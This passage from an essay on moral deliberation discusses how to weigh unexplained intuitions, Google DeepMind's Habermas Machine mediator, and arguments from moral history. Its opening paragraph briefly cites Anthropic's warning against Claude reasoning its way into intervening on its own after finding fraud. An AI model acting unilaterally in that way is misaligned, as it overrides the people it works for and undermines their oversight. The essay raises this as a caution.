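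Anthropic also warns that a series of plausible-looking steps can lead to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on. The warning covers cases such as Claude finding evidence of fraud and deciding to intervene on its own. The same caution would suit a delegate whose reasoning, through steps that each seem reasonable, leads to the conclusion that somebody should be killed.

This guidance concerns one model's judgment, and Anthropic doesn't discuss whether some outlooks are easier to argue for than others. Its rules on persuasion wouldn't remove the advantage of systematic theories either, because they forbid Claude to exploit people's psychological weaknesses but allow it to change their beliefs with well-reasoned arguments, and a utilitarian delegate has more of those than other delegates do.

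Nor does Anthropic say how much an unexplained intuition should count. Suppose a group is 70% confident that a plan is right, and the common-sense delegate says that it seems wrong to her. If she objects to 80% of wrong plans and 30% of right ones, the group's confidence should fall to

0.7 × 0.3 / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.47.

If she also objects to 70% of the right plans, the others' confidence in the plan should fall only to about 0.67. She can deserve influence without giving reasons, but the others need some idea of how often she is right, and in ethics they have no agreed way to check. If three delegates with the same upbringing share her reaction, their agreement counts for much less than three independent objections.

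An unexplained objection is also easy to fake. A chair might therefore allow each delegate only a few such objections, so that delegates have to save them for what matters most to them.

Some critics of Claude's constitution worry about where its moral judgments come from. A commentary in Lawfare calls its values Western and liberal, citing its emphasis on privacy and self-determination, and objects that Anthropic tells Claude to weigh competing values with little guidance on how. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, argues in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that common intuitions often go badly wrong when scale or economics matters. He thinks a blend of everyone's intuitions would be much better than most alternatives, but still not good enough.

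### A mediator that drafts a joint statement

People may not have to persuade one another if a mediator can find wording they all accept. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several group statements, and another model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each one. The group sees the draft that does best on these predictions, the members criticise it, and the machine writes a revised version.

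Tessler and colleagues built the Habermas Machine on Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model far weaker than current ones. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI tools for deliberation, reports that they tested it with 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023, and that its statements scored higher than human mediators' for clarity, informativeness and fairness. More than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), and the revised versions included points from dissenters.

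This might help the common-sense delegate a lot. She could write that the plan feels like a betrayal without having to defend this against anyone. The machine would do some of the articulating that, according to step 1, she finds difficult. She would only have to check the draft for her view and object if it was missing.

Tessler and colleagues didn't set out to test whether people who explain themselves well have more influence on the machine's draft. A preference for the machine's statements doesn't show whether they do, and it may partly reflect better writing. An experimenter could find out by writing the same opinion in a polished version and a clumsy one, keeping the other members' opinions the same, and comparing the resulting statements.

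The choice of what to optimise also affects who gets their way. Suppose five members would rate draft A at 6, 6, 6, 6 and 2 out of 7, and would all rate draft B at 5. A has the higher average, 5.2 against 5, but B is much better for the least satisfied member. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Palomo Hernández's argument that such design choices contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. It also cites Volpe's objection that a machine which searches for consensus may undermine the freedom of the discussion. Habermas himself, as Volpe reads him, didn't think people should steer a debate towards agreement. In practice, the easiest statement for everyone to endorse may also be one that leaves out the difficult question.

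Later work offers ways around this. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) treats common ground as whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. The mediator can also report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, so the common-sense delegate's objection could stand without a defence. *Habermolt* (2026) describes research by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents different opinions in proportion, so no single text has to satisfy everyone. Such a set would preserve a minority view, but a group with one ventilator or one heart would still have to decide who gets it.

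*Habermolt* has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because most people don't have time to read and answer drafts. That brings back the original difficulty. If a person isn't there to say that the draft has missed her point, the outcome depends on how well her representative understood it.

### Prejudice and moral progress

All these remedies could also have protected views that we are glad people gave up. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, then a capital crime in England. He examined the reasons people gave for the punishment, such as that sex between men weakened them or reduced the population, and found that none held up, which left only disgust. He never published the essay. In a parliament with fixed seats his delegate would have lost every vote, and a rule that counted intuitions as evidence would have counted the disgust. John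 Stuart Mill's arguments for the equality of women and Singer's for taking animal suffering seriously also went against what most people felt. Someone harmed by an outlook is surely entitled to ask for a reason.

Defenders of intuition can reply that explicit arguments have a mixed record too. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld the compulsory sterilisation of people whom Virginia considered mentally unfit. The Court reasoned that the nation could ask its best citizens to give their lives, so it could ask these people for a lesser sacrifice. Someone who found this argument monstrous but couldn't refute it would have been right to reject it. People also tend to remember the arguments behind changes they now approve of, which makes argument look more reliable than it was.

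Another reply is that many reformers relied on intuitions their audience already had. Abolitionists published the life stories of people who had escaped slavery, and readers who had never doubted the law could feel what was wrong with it. A parliament that welcomed testimony would have helped the abolitionists. Delegates could also count an intuition as evidence without treating it as decisive, and could follow Huemer in heavily discounting disgust.

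These replies work less well against a prejudice that nearly everyone shares and nobody questions. Yaacov would address it with a moral threshold, which excludes norms that people can't justify beyond their local or subjective origins. A country could value merit above equality, for example, but it couldn't discriminate against a religious minority. Yaacov's design is purely conceptual, and the threshold has a drawback for pluralists. It requires a justification before deliberation begins, so a sound intuition that nobody can explain might be excluded. The threshold also isn't neutral between theories, since Yaacov would rule out the refusal to sacrifice one person to save a million, a position that a strict deontologist might hold.

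Perhaps the best compromise is to let arguments change the seats, but not during a decision. Delegates would vote with the seats they came with. Later, the people they represent would hear equally well-prepared cases on each side and could change their support in a secret ballot. A merely clever argument would have to survive months of criticism before it could change any seats, while a good one could still succeed. But some people would be harmed during the delay. England went on hanging men for sodomy until 1835, fifty years after Bentham wrote his essay against punishing it, and a parliament that revised its seats once a decade would have allowed some of those executions before the next revision.
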